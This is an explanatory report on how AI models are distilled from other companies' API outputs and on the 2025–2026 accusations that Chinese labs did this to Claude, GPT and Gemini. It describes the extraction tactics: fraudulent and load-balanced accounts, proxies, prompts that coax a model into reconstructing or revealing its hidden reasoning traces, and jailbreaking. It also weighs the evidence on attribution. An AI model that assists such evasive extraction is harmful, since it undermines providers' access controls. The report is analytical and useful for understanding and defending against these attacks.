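# Distillation of US AI models through commercial API access, and whether the leak runs one way

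## How a model is trained on another company's API outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models through APIs to customers in many countries, and a customer building a rival model can train it on the answers. US companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Some people conclude that American capability leaks abroad through ordinary sales while nothing comparable comes back. Others think the leak is small, or that a good deal does come back. Who is right depends largely on what the answers contain and how much of the work of building a model they can replace.

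### What the customer receives

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, based on the text so far. It then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

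Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models, including the strongest American ones, keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the provider, which runs the model on its computers and sends back text.

### Two meanings of distillation

In *Lecture 7* of an online course on training language models, Lambert distinguishes a technical meaning of "distillation" from a looser one. In the technical sense, the student model has to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. In the looser sense, a developer trains a weaker model on text written by a stronger one, which is what people mean when they say that Chinese models distill from GPT or Claude.

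The technical method got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to compress large image and speech recognizers into small ones that would be cheap to run. They observed that a good classifier's wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being taken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being taken for a carrot, and such ratios reveal how the large network generalizes. The network produces a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

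$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that the tiny probabilities grow large enough to affect training. The student then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the student's own probability for answer $k$ at the same temperature. The loss is smallest when the two distributions agree. If the developer also has the correct answers $y$, a second term can train the student on those. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined form for language models:

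$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}\,\|\,p^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y,\,p)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct answer. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft targets shrinking as the temperature rises.

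Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After one correction to its bias against that digit, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for the other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

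Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation by applying the soft loss at every position $j$ of a text $t$ with source $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_j \sum_k q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the student's developer needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Most closed models do not provide these probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) call distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities "white-box" and distillation from its text alone "black-box", and they put GPT-5 in the black-box category. An API customer therefore cannot use the technical form of distillation, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*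 points out. Even with the probabilities, token-by-token matching normally requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens in the same way.

What remains is to train on the text. *SODA* (2026) gives the standard loss for a request $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, which written out token by token is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Training on another company's API outputs is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The training loss is a sum over the answer's tokens and excludes the request's. The procedure is the same whether a person or a model wrote the answers.

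Sampled text nevertheless aims at the same target as the probabilities do. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1. Someone with the weights reads off all three numbers. An API customer gets one word, and the student's loss on it is minus the log of the probability it gave that word. If the customer could ask again and again from the same point, the words would turn up in the ratio 6:3:1, and the average loss would be $-0.6\log p(\text{cat}) - 0.3\log p(\text{dog}) - 0.1\log p(\text{fox})$. That is the soft loss at temperature 1. In general,

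$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p(y)\big] = -\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The teacher's entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the student, so the student does best by making $p$ equal to $q$. Kim and Rush note the first equality in a footnote, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes sampled sequences as an unbiased estimate that leads to the same objective.

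In practice, though, nobody samples repeatedly from the same point. Within a few dozen words, a long answer differs from every other answer, so the student gets only one draw from each distribution. In one of their translation experiments, Kim and Rush found that the best output they could identify held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Hinton and colleagues argued that soft targets carry much more information per example and make the training signal less noisy, so the student needs fewer examples. A simulation in *Learning with Confidence* (2024) supports this for simple classifiers: estimates from probabilities were more accurate than estimates from bare labels at every sample size. Most of the information a language model's student loses this way seems to be in the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each position. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*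 (2026), students trained on only the teacher's 15 or so likeliest tokens at each position scored within half a percentage point of students trained on the full distribution, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An API customer can recover some of the loss by buying more text.

### Answers, grades and tasks

Even a teacher model that returns only text can write answers for a student model to copy, grade the student's attempts, and invent tasks for it to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions all of these uses in its account of what Chinese labs allegedly took from Claude.

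Grading matters most where no program can check the result. A developer gives the teacher a rubric, a list of criteria for one request, and the teacher's score for the student's answer becomes the student's reward. Lambert says a human comparison of two answers costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs under a cent. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so the number of tokens a customer bought can understate how useful they were for training. Task generation passes on even less of the teacher's wording, since the student may train entirely on its own attempts at the tasks.

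Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used a single closed model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to create tasks, attempt them and judge the attempts. Gemini made up users with different backgrounds, explored six websites as each of them, and wrote 3,000 tasks with hints about what success would look like. It then attempted the tasks without the hints and used the hints to judge the results. Lù and Reddy trained a small open-weight model with 9 billion weights on the 2,322 attempts judged successful. The small model's success rate on WebArena, a test of tasks on working websites, rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, compared with 51.2% for Gemini.

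### One coding task, from imitation to reinforcement learning

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe for training a model to repair software. Each task consists of a bug report, a snapshot of the program's code and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Some tests fail because of the bug and must pass after the repair, while the rest already pass and must continue to do so.

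Song and colleagues used two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, as teachers and ran them on each bug between 3 and 12 times in a sealed-off copy of the program. Each turn in a run consists of the model's reasoning, a command such as "open this file" or "run the tests", and the computer's reply. Most successful runs took 20 to 60 turns. The researchers dropped bugs that the teachers always or never fixed. They also discarded failed runs, so that the student model would imitate only successful ones. They then fine-tuned the student, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the reasoning and commands, leaving the computer's replies out of the loss.

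After SFT, the student fixed 57.8% of the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. Before SFT it scored 6.2%, but with different surrounding software, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The teacher at this stage doesn't have to be an open-weight model. The academic project *SWE-smith* (2025) trained students on successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

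Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student makes its own attempts and training adjusts it according to their scores. Song and colleagues gave it batches of 32 bugs with four attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 if every test passed and otherwise 0, and its advantage was its reward minus the average of the others in its group of $G$:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

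If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1 and each failure's is −1/3. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that bug, which is one reason to imitate a teacher first. RL raised the score from 57.8% to 61.4%.

It also exposed a fault that successful teacher runs alone could not have shown. Early on, about a fifth of the student's attempts ran out of time or turns. In about a quarter of those, the student had fixed the bug but kept writing more tests instead of submitting its work. The researchers changed the rules to submit unfinished work automatically for half credit.

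### Why the attempts must be the student's own

RL maximizes the student's average reward over what the student itself tends to write. A developer can rewrite that average so that it runs over another model's text, and *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) gives the formula:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

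Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ the student and $b$ the teacher. The correction needs $b$'s probabilities, but some APIs return only text. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that the correction also works poorly when the two models differ. If the student gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% below the teacher's, the ratio for the whole answer is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Nearly all of the teacher's answers then get almost no weight, and a rare few dominate the training.

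Two methods are partial exceptions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LUFFY, which mixes a stronger model's demonstrations with the student's own attempts during RL. Ye and colleagues trained a second model to tell GPT-5's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the second model scored as more like GPT-5's. This method also required the student to generate its own answers, and it beat plain imitation on every chat test they tried.

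Imitation also has a weakness that more teacher text does not fix. The student trains on situations the teacher reached, but in use it faces situations created by its own earlier output. Thinking Machines compares this to studying a grandmaster's games, where the moves are excellent but come from positions a novice rarely reaches. In the theory of imitation learning, a student that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step can accumulate losses proportional to $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps, compared with $\epsilon L$ if it trains on situations it reached itself. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models rather than a theorem about them. The experiments in *ExecCritic* (2026), in which the student had to write tests that reproduce a bug, fit the analogy. Additional teacher runs brought diminishing gains, and RL on the student's own tests then raised its success rate further, to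 62.2%.

The student's developer has to supply the computing power for all this generation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports batches of 16 coding tasks with 64 attempts at each, so 1,024 attempts must be run and tested before a single update. According to Interconnects, generation accounts for most of the computing power used in RL.

Developers who have the teacher's weights can use on-policy distillation, which can take less compute than reinforcement learning (RL). The student generates text and the teacher scores every token, which gives much more feedback than RL's one number per attempt. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team showing that RL raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The method can't be used through a text-only API because it needs the teacher's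 probabilities for the student's tokens.

### Reasoning traces and bare answers

Modern models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is usually far more useful for training than the answer. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, which gives the student model almost nothing to learn from. The trace behind it can run to thousands of words, each a training target, and it demonstrates the procedure the student must carry out on new questions.

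Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, measured how much more a student learns from full traces than from answers alone. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from a large Qwen model and trained students on the full traces, shortened versions or only the answers. With LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed, a 9-billion-weight Qwen student reached 86.2% accuracy with full traces, 81.5% to 83.0% with traces cut to roughly a tenth of their length, and 78.1% with answers only. A Llama student of similar size reached 65.7% with full traces and 59.0% with answers only. When they updated all of the Qwen student's weights, answer-only accuracy fell to 55.0%, but that student had mostly stopped ending its answers, so the LoRA figures are the fairer comparison.

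Traces also help on tasks with many steps. Lù and Reddy tested the parts of their web-browsing recipe separately and found that the teacher's written reasoning accounted for a measurable part of the student's gain. Providers of closed models therefore have a reason to hide or summarize their traces, and many do.

### Stolen weights

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. That requires copying the model's weights, which for a leading model probably take up several terabytes. A thief who copies them gets all the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. With enough chips to run the model, the thief can also modify it, read its traces in full and compute any probability, and so use every distillation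 method described above.

A distiller still needs a model to train on the text it collects. It can pretrain one on trillions of words or start from an open-weight model, as the coding researchers did. Reinforcement learning then requires chips, tasks and places to run them. Song and colleagues maintained about 13,000 packaged software environments. Distillation also takes engineering skill, since researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse, according to Interconnects. But the seller's chips produced the text, so a developer short of chips is effectively renting computing power when it buys answers. Toner accepts that distillation can let Chinese developers speed up or skip parts of the process.

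Developers routinely distill their own models too. Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer use, in which DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each field with RL and then distills the experts into a single model. Nvidia did the same with more than ten teachers. A student can even overtake its teacher. According to Interconnects, internal distillation explains much of why Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a period.

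Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method. Academics train on closed models' outputs, and Toner reports that most people in the field accept this as long as the new model does not compete commercially with the teacher model. Distillation becomes unauthorized when it breaks the provider's terms or access rules, though the training step may be the same.

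## What American developers accuse Chinese labs of

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission, and all three have reported people doing it anyway. OpenAI complained first, about the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations, counting the exchanges (requests and their replies) that it attributes to DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies.

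### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

In January 2025, Hangzhou-based DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that competed with American products at a lower price. The US stock market fell sharply. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI soon began raising concerns in private and opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization.

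Accounts differ on what the two companies claimed at the time. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, reports that both companies claimed DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* refers only to press reports that OpenAI researchers thought so. The suspicion drew attention partly because DeepSeek had reported low training costs and modest hardware. FDD argues that learning from a stronger model could help explain both.

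On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models while preparing its next model. OpenAI said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which forward requests and hide their origin. It also described networks of unauthorized resellers, and code that DeepSeek employees had written to collect outputs from US models automatically.

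The code alone proves little, because APIs are built for automated requests, but it is suspicious when combined with the hidden origin. Press reports of the letter describe methods but give no volumes, and the link between the accounts and DeepSeek rests on OpenAI's own review. OpenAI said the distillation it saw was mostly tied to China and occasionally to Russia, and had continued despite attempts to crack down on offenders.

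### Google's 100,000 prompts

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its own findings the same day in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its main example is a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks and told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

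Toner told the Senate that all three American companies had reported distillation by Chinese firms, but Google named no Chinese lab and blamed private companies and researchers around the world. In the same document, Google accused several hacking groups backed by the Chinese government of misusing Gemini in other ways, such as looking for weaknesses in software, so it was evidently willing to point to China where it thought it had the evidence. It also reported no direct attacks on its leading models by government-backed hackers during 2025.

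Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's document a self-assessment in which the company appears as both the victim and the hero. Accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic call for the same caution, since both also compete with the developers they accuse.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. On 23 February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used resellers to get around this restriction. It said the three companies had together generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic added Alibaba, the e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models, to the list of companies it accused.

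| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | What the requests sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for use in RL, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and image understanding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding over many steps, and the use and coordination of tools |
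| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

DeepSeek is the best known of the four, but it accounts for less than 1% of the February exchanges. In some of them, it asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. In others, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. This gets around the hiding of reasoning traces, although a trace written afterwards may not match the original reasoning. Anthropic also saw requests to rework questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

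Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, allegedly used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognize as one operation. It later focused more narrowly on extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer collecting training data would want to switch because a stronger model gives better examples. But people who use Claude for everyday programming also switch when a better version appears, so the speed of the move does not show what the requests were for. It suggests that whoever ran the traffic was watching Anthropic's releases and could redirect millions of requests quickly.

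Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported the letter's contents for Reuters on 24 June. According to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab ran the campaign from 22 April to 5 June 2026 through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called it the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (quoted in Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic also told the senators that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

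Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 640,000 a day, or roughly 26 for each of the 25,000 accounts. A busy programmer could easily exceed 26 a day, so a provider that looked at accounts one at a time might notice nothing unusual.

### Why the totals differ

Two totals for the four companies are in circulation, 44.8 million and 45.35 million. Both come from the same disclosures. In February Anthropic gave a rounded total of "over 16 million" as well as separate figures for the three labs, and the separate figures add up to more:

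$$0.15 + 3.4 + 13 = 16.55 \text{ million}$$

Adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to the rounded total gives 44.8 million, and adding it to the separate figures gives 45.35 million. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, uses the lower total as its headline figure and explains the difference. Every figure is a minimum, so the two totals are consistent. The paper's count of about 49,000 accounts also combines the two disclosures, so it would be too high if any account appeared in both.

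Both totals are now out of date. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic now attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or around 850 each, which is far more than the per-account average in the June letter.

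Adding the 151 million to the earlier total could count some exchanges twice, because the two Alibaba periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the overlap, the 151 million would still include more than 120 million others. Either the traffic grew enormously after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

The September disclosure also widened the list of accused companies. CyberScoop reports that it covers seven labs based in China, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, and that the Alibaba operators were collecting outputs from Claude Opus models. One distillation case involved Anthropic's stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, though Anthropic does not link that case to a company in its opening summary.

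Anthropic also made a new kind of allegation, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and had trained on Claude's responses. Such requests would be much harder to recognize than the distillation Anthropic had described in February, which involved many repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, because real customers ask about many different things in their own words.

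### Tying accounts to companies

Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and then who was behind them. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading requests over many accounts to get more of them through and avoid detection. Such signs are good evidence of a common operator, but that operator could be a reseller. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. SCSP notes that using such a service does not prove that a customer is distilling.

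Anthropic relied mainly on request metadata, the information that accompanies a request besides its text, to identify the operators. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with signs from the computer infrastructure and compared the traffic's timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also matched IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In some cases, other AI companies told Anthropic that they had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

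Some of these clues are stronger than others. A network address is weak evidence if the request came through a proxy, because the provider then sees the proxy's address. Timing is suggestive at best, because AI companies release models so often that traffic in almost any month will precede a launch. A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence, unless somebody else used that person's identity, but a genuine match shows only that the employee used Claude. AI researchers also use chatbots to write ordinary code, and a lab may buy model outputs to compare a rival's product with its own.

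Anthropic's argument about purpose therefore depends on the content and pattern of the requests. Its one example, which approximates the prompts it saw, is an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send that once, but Anthropic says variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. An office with a lot of data to analyse could also send repetitive prompts, but would have less reason to spread them over hundreds of false accounts.

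People outside Anthropic can check only peripheral details of this account, such as when the company released a Claude model, what MiniMax had announced and who worked at Moonshot. They can also download and test the labs' open-weight models. They can't see the traffic logs, payment records, metadata or list of accounts, and Anthropic has not named the companies that supported its findings. It wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. SCSP therefore labels the counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

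Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it argued in the February announcement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the public reaction notably sceptical. Many commentators pointed to Anthropic's own record of taking other people's work, including the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors over pirated books. This charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the traffic was real. Lichtenberg's observation that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits at that point is more relevant, because the labs could have demanded to see the logs in court.

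Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, and calls Anthropic's February disclosure the most detailed of the three. She seems right about the broad claim, since OpenAI and Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek of reaching their models through intermediaries, and a provider is well placed to count requests on its own system. The company names are probably right too, at least where Anthropic traced accounts to individual employees. The exact totals are a less reliable measure of training data, because an outsider can't tell how many of the counted exchanges any lab used to train a model.

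### When a model says it is Claude

Some people look for evidence of distillation in the Chinese models' answers. If a Chinese model says "I am Claude" when a user asks its name, it may have learned the phrase from Claude's outputs. But it could have done so without its developer ever sending a request to Anthropic, because people post chatbot conversations on the web and developers train on web text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, acknowledges that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but says DeepSeek did not include them intentionally.

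The weight of such an answer depends on how much more often it would come from a model that had been through unauthorized distillation than from one that had not. Let $D$ stand for unauthorized distillation from Claude and $C$ for the answer "I am Claude". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(\text{not } D\mid C)} = \frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(C\mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

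Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of distilled models would give this answer at least sometimes, and 10% of other models would. The answer then triples the odds of distillation, so someone who first thought distillation 50% likely should raise that to 75%. If 25% of other models would also give the answer, because so much of Claude's writing is on the web, the same person should raise it only to about 55%.

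The more of a model's writing people post online, the more easily another model can pick up its name by accident. A model's claim to be ChatGPT, which has been popular for years, is therefore probably weaker evidence of distillation than a claim to be some little-used model. A model might also learn from Claude indirectly, if its developer trained it on a public dataset that academics built from Claude's outputs, or on the outputs of another company's model that had learned from Claude.

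A model may have been distilled from Claude even if it never mentions Claude. A developer can search its training data for the name and delete or replace it, or add a few hundred examples in which the model gives the right name. And if the teacher only graded the student's answers, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek, the student's training data may contain no text written by Claude. With the first set of figures above, the absence of any mention would lower the probability of distillation only from 50% to about 44%. A wrong name is a reason to investigate further, but it can't establish where the text came from or how much of it there was.

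### What the accused companies have said

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to *Scientific American*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

The paper describes another source for R1's reasoning. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without worked examples to imitate. Programs checked its answers in mathematics and coding, so DeepSeek needed no stronger model to judge them. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the readable attempts that reached correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and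 DeepSeek's own V3 model helped tidy up the rest. DeepSeek then trained R1 on these examples before applying reinforcement learning to it.

If that description is complete, DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning traces. Outsiders can't confirm that it is complete, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University nevertheless called DeepSeek's answer "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce the method showed that it was probably good enough to work without them.

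In written testimony to the House select committee in 2026, Mahmood still described R1 as the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack, and added that DeepSeek had written of using external data to improve the model. But external data need not mean outputs bought from a competitor, and the DeepSeek paper attributes the reasoning examples to R1-Zero. On R1's reasoning, the published evidence supports DeepSeek more than it supports the accusation. That evidence does not cover the later conduct that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026.

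The companies have mostly not responded to those later accusations. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. OpenAI declined to comment on the letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February announcement when TechInformed wrote about it. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* did not get a reply either. Alibaba has contested other American charges, challenging its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and denying a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

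Silence is poor evidence of guilt, since lawyers may advise a company to say nothing whether or not the accusation is true. But it leaves the public without a detailed rebuttal, such as a claim that the accounts belonged to someone else or that staff used Claude only for routine work.

*Global Times* quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" in the AI race. Anthropic does not dispute that the technique is common. Its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's defence does not address.

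The Chinese government has responded more directly than the companies. Its Commerce Ministry rejected US officials' allegations of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

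## What the US government alleges and how China answers

The Chinese Commerce Ministry was answering a charge that the companies had made first and Washington had then adopted. Since April 2026 the White House, the State Department and three security agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Officials can combine reports from several providers with intelligence that no company has, so they could in principle settle questions that Anthropic or OpenAI can't settle from their own logs. So far they have published few details, some of which can't be right.

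### The memorandum and the cable

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China" to distill American models (quoted in PC Gamer). According to Asia Times, he accused them of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and of jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions. The memorandum names no companies (Defense One, 2026).

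Some press coverage overstated the charge. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* attributes the campaigns to "China-backed actors", but a company can be based in China without the government backing what it does. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes the distillers as breaking into American networks. The passages that reporters quote describe people who hid behind proxy accounts and sent prompts to a service, rather than people who broke into a network.

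The Examiner reports that Kratsios also conceded that the distillers do not replicate the full capabilities of the American models. Axios quotes a warning that companies which build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models as American detection improves. If Kratsios is right, better defences should visibly slow some Chinese labs. The administration promised to tell American companies what it knew about the distillers' tactics and to help them develop those defences.

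A day later the State Department cabled its posts around the world, according to Reuters, which saw the cable and whose report appears in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The department told diplomats to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts, and sent a separate message to Beijing for a formal protest to the Chinese government. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

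In the cable, the department repeated the concession, writing that distilled models are much cheaper and can look about as good on some tests, yet they "do not replicate the full performance" of the models they learned from. The point also supported the department's aim of warning foreign governments about the risks of using such models. DeepSeek had launched a preview of its V4 model that same day. There is some tension between telling buyers that the copies are inferior and telling Congress and the public that they threaten the American lead. Both can be true if the copies are good enough for most customers and still behind the best American models. Officials have not said how far behind they think the copies are.

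The department also claimed that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a student model learns only what its training text demonstrates. If a developer collects millions of answers about programming and none in which the teacher model refuses a dangerous request, the student will not learn to refuse, even if nobody stripped anything out. The department would need evidence of the developers' intent to show that the result was deliberate.

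### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the three in the cable. They say these companies have extracted "billions of tokens" through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

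| Company | When | American models the agencies list | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
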